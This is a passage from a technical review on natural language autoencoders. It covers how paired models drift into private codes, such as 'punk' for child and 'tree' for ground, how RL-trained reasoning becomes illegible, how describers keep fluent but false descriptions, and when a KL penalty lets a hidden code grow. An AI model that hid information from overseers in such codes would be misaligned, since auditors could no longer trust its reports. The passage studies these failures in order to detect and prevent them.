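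The fluency reward accounted for most of the improvement in English, and grounding added one or two points in every row. Even the best combination did not quite bring the English score back to 27.18. A model of the same size that translated French directly into German scored 30.73, which is roughly the upper limit for the pair's German score.

Surprisingly, every constraint on the English improved the pair's German scores. The drifted language therefore conveyed the caption less well than the constrained English did, and the pair drifted into it because nothing prevented it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by leaving fewer possible languages to search through. An NLA does face a trade-off between capacity and readability that can favor a private code, but a pair can also drift when it gains almost nothing by it, so a small potential gain in FVE is little reassurance.

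### What the fluency reward repaired

BLEU counts articles and full stops as well as nouns, so a higher score doesn't show that the speaker recovered the meaning. Lee and colleagues also measured what share of the words in the human translation the speaker produced, by word type. Without constraints, it produced 57% of the determiners (words such as "the"), 38% of the nouns and 32% of the adjectives. With the fluency reward, determiners rose to 72%, but nouns rose only to 39% and adjectives fell to 21%. Adding grounding to the fluency reward brought nouns to 43% and adjectives back to 33%. The fluency reward mostly restored the small words that make a sentence look like English. It also taught the speaker to add quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions.

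The clearest private code in the study was the word "punk", which the speaker used to mean "child" in one run with no constraints. For a caption about a child sitting on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced a correct German sentence about the child on the rock. None of the training data used "punk" in connection with children, so the pair must have acquired this meaning during joint training. "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test messages where the English caption had "child", so the swap was not an accident. Lee and colleagues saw a few swaps like this when they used the fluency reward and none when they also added grounding.

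The code also lost information. Another message about a "punk" came from a caption in which a toddler sits at a table eating a snack. The listener got the child and the table right but described the child as reading a book instead of eating.

### A picture game with human listeners

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) put people in the listener's place, which the translation game had not done. The speaker sees two clip-art scenes, usually involving two children called Mike and Jenny, and describes one of them. The listener sees the same scenes and tries to pick the one described. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong.

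Each speaker and its own listener learned together. Lazaridou and colleagues then tested every speaker with a fixed listener model trained on human captions and with people, who made 400 choices for each speaker. The table shows how often each listener chose correctly when the two scenes were similar.

| Speaker | Its own listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents its own symbols, reward only | 98% | – | 50% |
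| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioning model, then reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Captioning model, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Captioning and reward together, captions weighted 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Captioning and reward together, captions weighted 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Reranker (product of experts), caption probability ignored | 92% | 81% | 81% |
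| Reranker (product of experts), caption probability included | 91% | 83% | 78% |
| Reranker (noisy channel) | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker in the top row started from random weights and sent messages of ten symbols, drawn from a set of 100 meaningless ones. It did best with its own listener, while people did no better than chance with its messages. The captioning model in the next row was trained on human captions to describe pictures. It received no reward and did not use the other scene, so its captions often fitted both scenes.

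The rows that combine captioning with reward are the closest to an NLA. In all four versions where reward training changed the captioning model's weights, people understood the messages less well than before. One version used a KL penalty, the same type of penalty that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add to the describer's reward. The penalty prevented gibberish, but people still chose correctly only 69% of the time with that speaker, compared with 78% for the captioning model trained without reward.

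In the rerankers, the captioning model stayed fixed and proposed 20 captions for each picture. The reward trained only a small component that chose one of them. In the noisy-channel version, this component combined an estimate of how well each caption would lead a listener to the right picture with the probability the captioning model assigned to that caption. The noisy-channel reranker had one of the lowest scores with its own listener and the highest score with people. Across the whole table, a speaker's score with its own listener barely predicts its score with people. An NLA's FVE is also a score with the speaker's own listener, in this case the reconstructor.

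### Three kinds of drift and how to measure them

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. For example, the captioning model trained on reward without a KL penalty wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. They measure structural drift by the log probability of the message, $\log p(m)$, under a language model that has not seen the picture. The original captioning model scored about −8.7, the version with the KL penalty −11.8, and the version without it −442.

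Semantic drift means that the literal meaning of the message no longer fits the picture. Lazaridou and colleagues measure it with $\log p(m \mid i)$, the log probability that a model assigns to the message $m$ when given the picture $i$. When human captions of the picture are available, they also count how many words and three-word sequences the message shares with those captions.

Their example of semantic drift comes from the reranker that ignored caption probability. For a tent standing on the ground, it wrote "the tent is in the tree", and they describe it as occasionally using "tree" to mean the ground. The sentence is good English, and a listener trained alongside this speaker can learn what "tree" stands for. The reranker's own listener chose correctly 92% of the time, while people chose correctly 81% of the time. Shifted word meanings would help explain that gap.

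Some invented probabilities show how such a message passes the fluency measure. Suppose a language model without the picture gives "the tent is on the ground" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "the tent is in the tree" 1 in 2,000. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −7.6. Both are higher than the captioning model's average of −8.7, so both sentences look fine, and a reader without the picture can't tell which is true. A model given the picture, which shows the tent on the ground, might give them probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000, with logarithms of −3.9 and −10.8. The picture makes the true sentence twenty times more likely and the false one twenty-five times less likely.

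The semantic measure does catch this sentence, but the error could still go unnoticed in an average over many messages. If one message in twenty contained a swap like this, the average would fall by only about 0.35. In the real experiment, the reranker that called the ground a tree scored −10.2 for fluency and −8.8 with the picture, an improvement of 1.4, compared with only 0.9 for the original captioning model. By that comparison, the reranker's messages look well matched to their pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues found the misused word by reading the messages.

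Lazaridou and colleagues consider pragmatic drift the most severe kind and the hardest to detect automatically. It occurs when a person and the trained listener interpret the same message differently, even though the message may be fluent and true. They measure it by subtracting the human success rate from the listener's. This gap also grows when the other two kinds of drift are present, as with the invented symbols, where it was 48 points. To test whether pragmatic drift could occur alone, they ruled out bad English and false statements by limiting the speaker to choosing among up to five captions that people had written for the target picture.

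When joint training changed only the listener's normal weights and the component that chooses the caption, people scored 92% and the listener 88%. Lazaridou and colleagues then let training also change the network that the speaker uses to process pictures, and people scored 90% and the listener 92%. When training could change the listener's picture network as well, people fell to 88% and the listener rose to 96%. If each figure rests on 400 choices, as in the main experiment, the 4-point fall among people could be chance. The listener's score minus people's rose from −4 to +8 points, which is too large a change to be chance.

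In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had given the sentence some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was slightly darker. The pair couldn't change the captions' wording, but a choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits and picking one of two scenes takes only one, so the choice of caption could still work as a code.

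### How the kinds of drift match the forms of private code

Each kind of drift corresponds to one of the forms that a private code could take in an NLA.

| Kind of drift | Form of private code | Example | Measure in the picture game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Garbled text | "it is camping camping" | Probability of the message without the picture |
| Semantic | False claims that the partner decodes by convention | "punk" for a child, "tree" for the ground | Probability of the message given the picture, overlap with human captions |
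| Pragmatic | Loaded wording | "Mike has a hat", true of both scenes | Trained listener's success minus people's success |

A message can be both garbled and false, as in "A punk sitting sitting on on a broken." In NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that writing quality declined steadily over joint training in the Claude pairs, which is mild structural drift. The decline doesn't establish that the reconstructor uses the oddities, since writing can also get worse when training doesn't reward good writing.

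The measures are harder to apply to activation describers than the categories are. Evaluators can check claims about the passage the target model was reading against the passage itself, which takes the place of the picture. But they can't use the passage to settle claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which are the claims auditors care about most. The pragmatic measure has a more basic problem, because a person can choose between two pictures but can't write out a vector of several thousand numbers. Any comparison with a human reader therefore needs a different task or a model in place of the human.

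### How today's pairs differ

The speaker and listener in the translation game were recurrent networks with a single layer of 256 units. Bazzani and Mossing start both halves of their NLA from Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language models, draws the same contrast between emergent-language research, where fairly small networks usually learn their messages together, and newer methods that start from large pretrained models. Large pretrained models encode far more about what English words mean, so a swap like "punk" for "child" should be harder to establish.

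Both older studies gave their agents supervised training in English before any reward, and the agents drifted anyway. An NLA also gets a warm start, and it starts from a better position because it builds on a large model's general training. Still, the older results are a reason not to treat a good start as a lasting safeguard.

The captions in these games were around a dozen words long, while an activation description can run to nearly 500 tokens. The extra length leaves more room for plain statements and reduces the effect of any one odd word on the reward, but it also leaves many more places for private conventions to form.

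The target probably matters most. A listener that picks the right picture earns the whole reward, so a pair that succeeds 98% of the time has little left to gain. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 still has 30% of the variance to explain, so the pressure weakens during training but doesn't stop. English can also fully express a caption, but may not be able to fully express an activation.

An NLA also keeps the roles fixed, with one model always writing and the other always reading. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compared populations of agents. When half the agents only spoke and half only listened, they reached 95% success without a common language, because the listeners learned each speaker's habits separately. A shared language emerged when every agent both spoke and listened. The describer in an NLA has only one reader, which can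 adapt to it.

Later researchers have tried several ways to prevent drift, including mixing human examples into joint training, seeded iterated learning, and grounding (*Drawing with Strangers*, 2026). Lazaridou and colleagues also tried using the fixed listener to supply the reward. With the simpler reranker, people's success rose from 81% to 86%, but the fixed listener reached 93%, so some of the gap between people and the listener remained. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) similarly reports that a fixed listener largely prevents drift, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's statistical quirks.

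### Drift in a language model's own reasoning

Most of the evidence from pretrained language models comes from training with no second model. Developers reward reasoning models for correct final answers, whether or not anyone else can follow the reasoning the models write out first. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 such models and found that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the answer. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible.

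Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. They took three small pretrained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and trained them on school mathematics problems. For each model, they did five runs of reinforcement learning from correct answers and five of imitating worked solutions. They then cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and gave it, without the question, to three models that had taken no part in the training. They measured legibility by how often these models could guess the answer the trained model would give, whether or not it was correct.

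Sullivan and Koller found that Llama and Gemma produced reasoning that was harder to follow when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained by imitation. The area between the two legibility curves was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, where a negative value means that reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning. The difference remained when they compared runs with similar accuracy. For Qwen, the area was 0.02, which is practically no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour and is largely absent when training only has to bring out an existing skill.

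The drifted text is odd but hardly a cipher. One problem asks for the price of grooming a dog, which is $100 before a 30% discount. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and then reached the correct answer of $70. Another solution contains "2 - 25 = 23", which reverses the subtraction but gives the right result. The phrase about the dog resembles the semantic drift in the older studies because a familiar expression stands for something else and still leads to the right answer.

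The comparison is between reinforcement learning and imitation, and it does not show how legible each model was before training, so part of the difference may come from imitation making the text clearer. The readers were also small models, which may fail on phrasing that a person would follow easily. The model that writes the reasoning is the only one that has to use it, whereas in an NLA the reader adapts too, which ought to make drift easier.

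Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't imply that good performance requires unreadable text, because the result depends heavily on how they define drift. They define it as the KL divergence of the model from the distribution of human language, which is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to something a person might write. A model that always wrote flawless English and gave the correct answer would count as infinitely drifted, because people sometimes give wrong answers. In the translation game, which is the closer parallel to an NLA, the constrained pairs scored better.

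Their last experiment is more directly useful to someone who trains NLAs. They replaced the outside readers with models from the other runs, which had the same starting weights and training problems but a different random seed. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation. Each run had drifted in its own direction. If describers behave the same way, a list of the odd phrases one pair came to rely on may not help much in checking the next pair.

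## Choosing the text the pair starts from

People who train an NLA can't predict which habits a run will pick up, but they choose the ones it starts with. The describer and reconstructor learn these from the example descriptions in the warm start. The examples determine the language and layout of the pair's descriptions, and they have a lasting effect on how much of the content is true.

### Examples written without the activation

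Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last remaining token. They then give the shortened passage to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask for the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next words, telling it to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. The describer learns to produce Opus's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from that text.

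One passage recounts arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote five short paragraphs about it. In the first, it wrote that the dynasty's name needs completing, since the full title appeared twice earlier. The next three cover the coming account of a cabinet meeting, the chronicle's formal style and the likelihood of quoted dialogue. The last returns to the fragment "Jos" and what has to follow it.

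Opus had the passage but not the activation, so its text is a guess about the target model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "leads the witness". They wanted examples that read more like a description of a model's internal processing than a plain summary, and they accept that this introduces unknown biases. To limit these biases, they mostly used raw text instead of chats, because with a chat Opus would also have to guess at an assistant's persona, but they did not study the question carefully. The examples taught NLAs to do something close to summarizing, and an analysis by Anurin, cited by Denamganaï, finds that the released NLAs largely summarize their input.

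Bazzani and Mossing use a shorter version of the recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the text before each chosen position and lists the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token. They take five positions from each of 100,000 web documents, or about half a million in total.

The prompt also sets conventions that readers of the finished descriptions may not know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask Opus to put the most important features first, to use words such as "typically" when the model would be uncertain, and to reserve the final paragraph for the end of the passage. A reconstructor trained on these examples can learn to give the opening paragraph the most weight, but a person who hasn't read the prompt won't know that the order matters. The warm start can therefore give a pair a mild private code before joint training begins, although publishing the prompt is enough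 to make this code readable.

### What happened without it, and what lasted

Before introducing the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began joint training with plain copies of the target model. In some of those runs, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising. They credit the warm start and the KL penalty with keeping later descriptions readable.

Describers keep the style of their warm-start examples through joint training. Claude's summaries were short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the trained describers still wrote that way at the end. The sample descriptions that Bazzani and Mossing print from their baseline pair show the same thing. Each has three paragraphs, and the last paragraph opens with the words "Final token". One of them describes an announcement by a Korean language program that is giving out Cornell gift cards. The describer got the layout, the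 subject and the last few words of the passage right, but it got the university wrong, placing the event at UC Berkeley in one clause and at Loyola Chicago in the next.

A stable layout is therefore weak evidence that the text under the headings has kept its original meaning, and it may make a description look more trustworthy than it is.

### Starting from questions and nearby tokens

Chalnev's pair, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, had a different warm start. The describer trained on about 50,000 examples, none of which included a description to imitate. In some, it answered questions about a model's behavior from an activation, and in others it produced the tokens surrounding the one the activation came from.

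After 4,000 steps of joint training, the describer's output was mostly guesswork about the surrounding text. It usually captured only the words just before the activation, although at full stops it often wrote something closer to a summary of the sentence. When the target model was reading simple sums, the describer tended to answer 5, 10, 12 or 15, regardless of the correct result. For problems with two-digit answers, it never gave the exact answer in 50 attempts. A linear probe on the same kind of activation identified the first digit every time, so the information was in the activations but the describer failed to report it.

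Gaps in the training text also affected the results. When the training text was only in English, another model reading the descriptions identified the passage's language with 50.7% accuracy, little better than chance, while a probe reached 99.5%. Accuracy from the descriptions was 78.5% for a second version trained on multilingual text.

Chalnev's tentative explanation is that joint training reinforces whatever the describer is already doing. If the describer begins with descriptions, the reconstructor learns to read them, and the reward then favors more descriptions. In the same way, the reward favors guessing the original text if the describer begins by doing that. Chalnev did not compare the two starting points, but Zhang and Turner (2026) later ran a more extreme version of the comparison, in which the describer began with falsehoods.

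### A warm start made of false statements

Zhang and Turner wrote the Alignment Forum post about the pair whose statements were 99.3% implausible. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and changed only the example descriptions. To save money and time, they used 20,000 web documents instead of the original configuration's 100,000. Their normal pair reached an FVE of 0.70. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives 0.752 for the released pair, measured on a mixture of web text and chats.

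Zhang and Turner first tested a sentence that joint training ought to remove. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," adapted from the Roman senator Cato, to every example. After the warm start, the describer ended every description with it. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 iterations of joint training. It was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of the 150-token limit. Zhang and Turner then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the wording of the examples, which should be harder to remove. After 100 iterations, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, only 0.6% did.

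For the main experiment, Claude was asked to identify the two or three most important features of a passage and replace them with related nonsense that was entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, that the text had listed exactly four materials, and that "wheat" ended a digression about Japanese pottery. Not everything Claude wrote was false, because it almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly.

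Zhang and Turner call a statement plausible if it is objectively true, for example that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. They avoid the word "true" because it might suggest that the statement correctly describes the target model's computation, which nobody can check. To measure plausibility, they had the describers write descriptions for 1,000 passages that neither pair had trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored every claim from 0 to 1 against the passage. Zhang and Turner told it to be lenient with partial credit, give nonsense a zero and skip claims it could not settle.

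The table gives the results, along with two further runs that help interpret them. The second column shows how well the reconstructor did after the warm start when it read the example texts, before it worked from the describer's output.

| Example texts | FVE from the example texts | FVE after joint training | Plausible after warm start | Plausible after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
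| Claude's false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Only the last paragraph of Claude's normal guesses | – | 0.67 | – | – |
| The last 64 tokens of the passage | 0.81 | 0.67 | – | – |

After joint training, the false and normal pairs reconstructed almost equally well, but the false pair was still about ten times less plausible. Training also made the normal pair less plausible. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that the reconstruction objective does not select against false descriptions. The Carthage runs are consistent with this interpretation, since training removed text that didn't help the reconstructor and kept text that did, whether or not it was true.

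### Why the false start did not correct itself

After a normal warm start, the ordinary meanings of words protect a pair from sudden changes of code. A warm start on false descriptions makes those descriptions resistant to change in the same way. Suppose the examples described egg recipes as welding manuals and car repairs as egg recipes. The reconstructor would learn to return an egg vector for "welding" and a car vector for "eggs". The first time the describer accurately wrote "eggs" about an egg recipe, the reconstructor would return the car vector, the error would be large, and GRPO would make the accurate description less probable.

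Claude's false statements did not follow a fixed swap like this, so the barrier in the real experiment was lower. But they were still related to the true subject. For a textile workshop, Claude invented fishing villages and pottery. A reconstructor that sees thousands of such pairs can learn that mentions of old fishing villages tend to go with folk crafts. Zhang and Turner suggest that the statements might carry information in this way, and compare it to subliminal learning. If they are right, the text is a private code in fluent English that a paraphrase would not expose.

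Their other, more mundane explanation is that the false pair still quoted the final word correctly, which may have been enough. Earlier work had found that removing the final paragraph of a description badly damages the reconstruction, while removing the rest does very little damage. To follow this up, Zhang and Turner trained a pair on the final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 iterations. If this explanation is right, the false claims are mostly padding around one accurate quotation, and the reconstructor has little need for a code.

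The quoted words can't fully explain how well the reconstructor did, at least at the start. Both sets of examples normally quoted the last words correctly, yet the reconstructor got an FVE of 0.61 from the normal texts and 0.33 from the false ones. Most of that difference must have come from the other content of the normal texts. During joint training, the false pair made up the difference without becoming much more truthful by the judge's standard. Its describer might have quoted the recent words more fully, revealed more of the general subject, or made its false claims more regular. Only the last of these would be a private code. One test would be to swap the false claims between descriptions, leave the quoted endings in place, and measure how far FVE falls.

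*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, reports a related test on a pair for Qwen 3.6-27B with an ordinary warm start. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the passage. Replacing these with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, more than half of the pair's total of 0.413. Replacing topics and remarks on style lowered it by only 0.072. In one description, changing "Bing Maps" to a payment service and "Redmond, WA" to Austin ruined the reconstruction.

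The reconstructor was clearly using details that were mostly false, but the test doesn't show that it used only the false ones. The replaced details included quotations, and an accurate quotation of the last word could account for a good part of the loss. People, like the reconstructor, can also get useful information from a wrong name. For example, "Bing Maps" in a description of another mapping product would mislead a reader about the product but not about the subject.

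### Objections to the experiment

Zhang and Turner point out that they tested one small, fairly dated model with little data. This caveat matters for the fall from 21% to 7.6%, the most worrying figure for anyone who trains a pair in the normal way. In the Claude pairs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during joint training, and the Claude Opus 4.6 pair was far more accurate than either of Zhang and Turner's despite a lower FVE. The decline may come from small models, short descriptions or limited data.

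The measure also understates how useful the descriptions are. For a passage about exercise machines that broke off at "exer", the false pair described a book on designing exercise programs for rehabilitation, with routines that combine the upper and lower body. The passage mentioned no such book, but a reader would still learn that its subject was exercise. Zhang and Turner say that both pairs were vaguely on theme and that nearly all their details were invented. Getting the theme right adds little to a score that counts claims when each description also contains several invented quotations. Denamganaï adds that Zhang and Turner do not address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. However, a harsh judge would lower both pairs' scores and would not obviously produce a tenfold difference between them.

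Nobody would deliberately start a pair from false descriptions in practice, so the experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary runs reach the same result. It does show that the loss won't correct a run that starts badly. Dingeto's synthetic pairs started from correct descriptions and still came to rely on false wording.

A reader of the post asked what would happen if the starting text were chosen mechanically, for example by taking the last few tokens of the passage. The reply reported a new run in which the describer was first trained to quote the last 64 tokens, which it did badly. After this warm start, the round trip from activation to text and back had an FVE of only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new normal pair. Joint training raised both to about 0.67. By then the describer was writing imitations of the passages. Given a passage from Aristophanes on what people learn from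 their enemies, it produced archaic prose about friendship, and for some paleo recipes it invented a cookbook and correctly stopped at "macaron".

The new normal pair apparently ended at 0.67, while the earlier one had reached 0.70. The reply contained no firm explanation beyond randomness between runs, and described the experiment as a quick one. If repeated runs differ by 0.03, the 0.02 gap between the pair that started from lies and the normal pair could be noise. In that case, FVE would not help distinguish between a pair that started from lies and one that started from Claude's best guesses.

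### What to check before training

The example descriptions are the easiest text in the process to audit, because the source passage for each one is known. *NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)*, a public dataset, stores each description with its activation and source text. A trainer can have a model check the descriptions' claims against the passages and remove the false ones before the describer or reconstructor trains on them.

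True examples are not enough, though. Zhang and Turner's normal pair was only 21% plausible after the warm start, before the reward had any influence. This is probably partly because Claude could see the names and numbers in a passage, while the describer has to produce them from an activation that may not contain them. Imitation then teaches the describer to supply a likely name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a procedure that could detect this. To choose how strongly to scale the activation, they train the describer once on correct descriptions and once on randomly reassigned ones, and compare the final losses. A large gap means that the describer is getting information from the activation. Comparing the losses on only the names and numbers would show whether it can get those from the activation too. If that gap is close to zero, the examples would be better without those details.

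Some examples make claims that no passage can confirm. One part of the Qwen3-8B dataset gives every description four fixed components, including the model's persona and its goal. If the labeling model fills in a goal for every activation, the describer learns to always report one, and an auditor may later mistake a product of the template for a discovery about the model. A useful check is how often the examples leave such a field empty or express doubt.

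The source of the example descriptions also matters. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* describes a replication that used Fraser-Taliente's released checkpoints to write them. If the older pair had a private code, the new pair would learn it as though it were plain English, and reading the examples would not reveal it. Descriptions from a model that has never been part of an NLA avoid that particular risk.

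Even an outside model has habits of wording that vary with the passage, and both halves of the pair normally learn them. An easy precaution would be to have one model write the describer's examples and a different model write the reconstructor's. The two halves would then share the ordinary meanings of words but fewer of one writer's quirks. The reconstructor would probably start with a slightly lower FVE than with shared examples, and the size of that drop would roughly indicate how much it had been relying on the wording.

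## Keeping the describer close to human language during training

Good example descriptions give an NLA a readable starting point, but nothing in the reconstruction loss keeps it there. The usual brake is the KL penalty. If $\pi(z\mid h)$ is the probability that the describer writes description $z$ for activation $h$, and $q$ is a fixed reference model, the describer's training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\big[r(h,z)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\,q\big)$$

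where $r$ is the reward for reconstruction and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln\pi(z\mid h)-\ln q(z)$ over the describer's own samples. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

If a describer always uses a phrase that the reference would use one time in ten, the penalty is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Dropping the phrases that the reference would use the other nine times adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages strange wording much more than monotony.

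If the reconstructor were fixed, the best describer under this objective would be $\pi^*(z\mid h)\propto q(z)\,e^{r(h,z)/\beta}$. When one description's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, the ratio of their probabilities is about 2.7 times what it is under the reference $q$. The larger $\beta$ is, the larger the differences in reward must be to move the describer away from the reference.

### What the reference knows about the activation

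In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev used the original Qwen3-8B as the reference and gave it only the generated text, without the describer's prompt or the activation. A penalty of this kind limits how much information the description can carry. Write $\bar\pi(z)$ for the describer's overall probability of writing $z$, averaged over all activations. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\,q\big)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(z\mid h)}{\bar\pi(z)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\bar\pi(z)}{q(z)}\right]$$

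$$=I(h;z)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\Vert\,q)\;\ge\;I(h;z)$$

Here $I(h;z)$ is the mutual information between activation and text, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is at least $I(h;z)$. For the Gemma-3-27B pair, the rough estimate with 500 equal directions was 446 bits at an FVE of 0.71. If the reference never sees the activation, the average penalty for text carrying that much information would be at least 309 nats, or about 0.6 nats per token over 500 tokens.

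The cap applies to true content and code alike. Late in the "hound" example, the describer writes the word 40% of the time when the hidden component is positive and never when it is negative. If the reference writes it 20% of the time, the overall frequencies match, so the second term is zero and the penalty for the code is only the 0.24 bits of information it carries. A plain remark that conveyed 0.24 bits would incur at least as large a penalty. The second term penalizes text that looks unlike the reference's text overall, such as rows of semicolons.

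Chalnev's choice may also have made the penalty push the describer towards guessing the source text, which is mostly what the describer did. A model given a text with no prompt scores it as a stand-alone passage, and it assigns a higher probability to an ordinary passage than to an analysis of one. Chalnev attributes the guessing to the training signal and the starting point, which could be enough to explain it.

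Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead penalize departure from the describer as it stood after the warm start. That reference sees the activation, so the describer incurs no penalty for writing what the reference would have written, and the information bound no longer holds. Suppose the warm-started describer names the city in a passage 1% of the time and otherwise writes "a city". Naming it every time incurs a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6 nats (6.6 bits). If there are 1,000 equally likely cities, the information about the city rises from about 0.1 bits to 10, which is a larger increase than the penalty. The describer can therefore do more often what it already did occasionally, with only a small penalty. That helps if the occasional behavior was accurate, but the penalty is just as small for expanding an occasional habit of naming the wrong city in a consistent way. If the describer learned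 to invent names during the warm start, it is also penalized for stopping.

The reference model can also change during training. *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, from ServiceNow AI Research, describes a KL penalty with an EMA model, whose weights are a running average of earlier weights. The ServiceNow researchers reproduced earlier work on language drift, found that the baseline methods were "not as bad as reported", and outperformed the earlier remedies with this penalty. The weakness of a moving reference for an NLA is that it limits how fast the describer changes but not how far, because a convention that forms slowly becomes part of the reference.

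### How strong the penalty has to be

The "hound" code also lets us compare the reward and penalty directly. In its early stage, the describer writes "hound" for 22% of positive values and 18% of negative values. We assume the reference writes it 20% of the time in both cases. The component again accounts for one five-hundredth of the variance, and the reward is the negative of the unexplained fraction.

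When the component is positive, writing "hound" instead of "dog" increases the reward by 0.24/500, or 0.00048. The penalty pulls the other way by $\beta$ times the change in the log odds of "hound", which is 0.12 when its probability rises from 20% to 22%. With $\beta$ = 0.01, the pull is 0.0012, more than twice the reward, so the code fades. With $\beta$ = 0.001, the pull is 0.00012, less than the reward, so the code grows.

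There is a simple threshold behind these numbers. Let $s$ be the component's share of the variance, $p$ the usual frequency of "hound" and $\delta$ the small bias in that frequency. The reward for following the bias is about $2s\delta/(p(1-p))$, and the pull of the penalty is about $\beta\delta/(p(1-p))$. The bias and the frequency cancel, so the code can grow from a small beginning only if

$$\beta<2s$$

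With $s$ = 1/500, the threshold is 0.004. It is the same for rare and common words, though training has fewer chances to respond to the bias when a word is rare.

A plain statement has no such threshold. If the reconstructor can already interpret "past tense", writing it for a past-tense passage increases the reward from the start, and the describer will write it more often at any $\beta$. The penalty therefore favors ordinary meanings over new conventions, although the information bound is the same for both. This advantage applies only against conventions that start from nothing. If the example descriptions already had habits of wording that varied with the passage, the reconstructor learned them in the warm start, and the reward can strengthen them immediately.

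GRPO can undo much of this protection. The usual implementation divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, then adds the KL penalty as a separate term. With the standard deviation of 5% assumed earlier, the division multiplies every difference in reward by 20. This raises the threshold for $\beta$ from 0.004 to 0.08, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 no longer stops the code, though sampling noise would still slow it. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before the division would keep the original threshold. Anyone who copies a value of $\beta$ from another project should check which order its code uses.

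### Dropping the logarithm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first took the logarithm of the error because Gemma-3-27B produces a few activations much longer than the rest. These outliers caused very large errors, which the logarithm compressed. The current method scales every activation to length 1 before computing the error, so the original reason no longer applies.

They tried removing the logarithm in informal experiments. Training converged more slowly and the describer did slightly worse on their chain-of-thought metrics, but its writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE. They give no figures, so this is only a lead for other trainers to follow up.

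The KL penalty is one possible explanation. The slope of $-\ln e$ has magnitude $1/e$, so removing a given amount of error adds more to the reward as the error shrinks, while the penalty stays the same. When FVE rises from 0.38 to 0.71, the unexplained fraction falls from 0.62 to 0.29, and the same improvement adds about twice as much to the reward at the end as at the start. In the "hound" example, the threshold on $\beta$ rises from about 0.006 to 0.014, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 would suppress the code early in the run but permit it later.

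This explanation works only if the training code doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because that division cancels most of the change in scale. For the earlier group with errors of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the logarithm changes the advantages only from +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 to about +1.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −1.3. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so removing the logarithm there might improve the writing much less. The experiment is easy to run because it changes only one line of the reward.

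### Why fluent falsehoods get through

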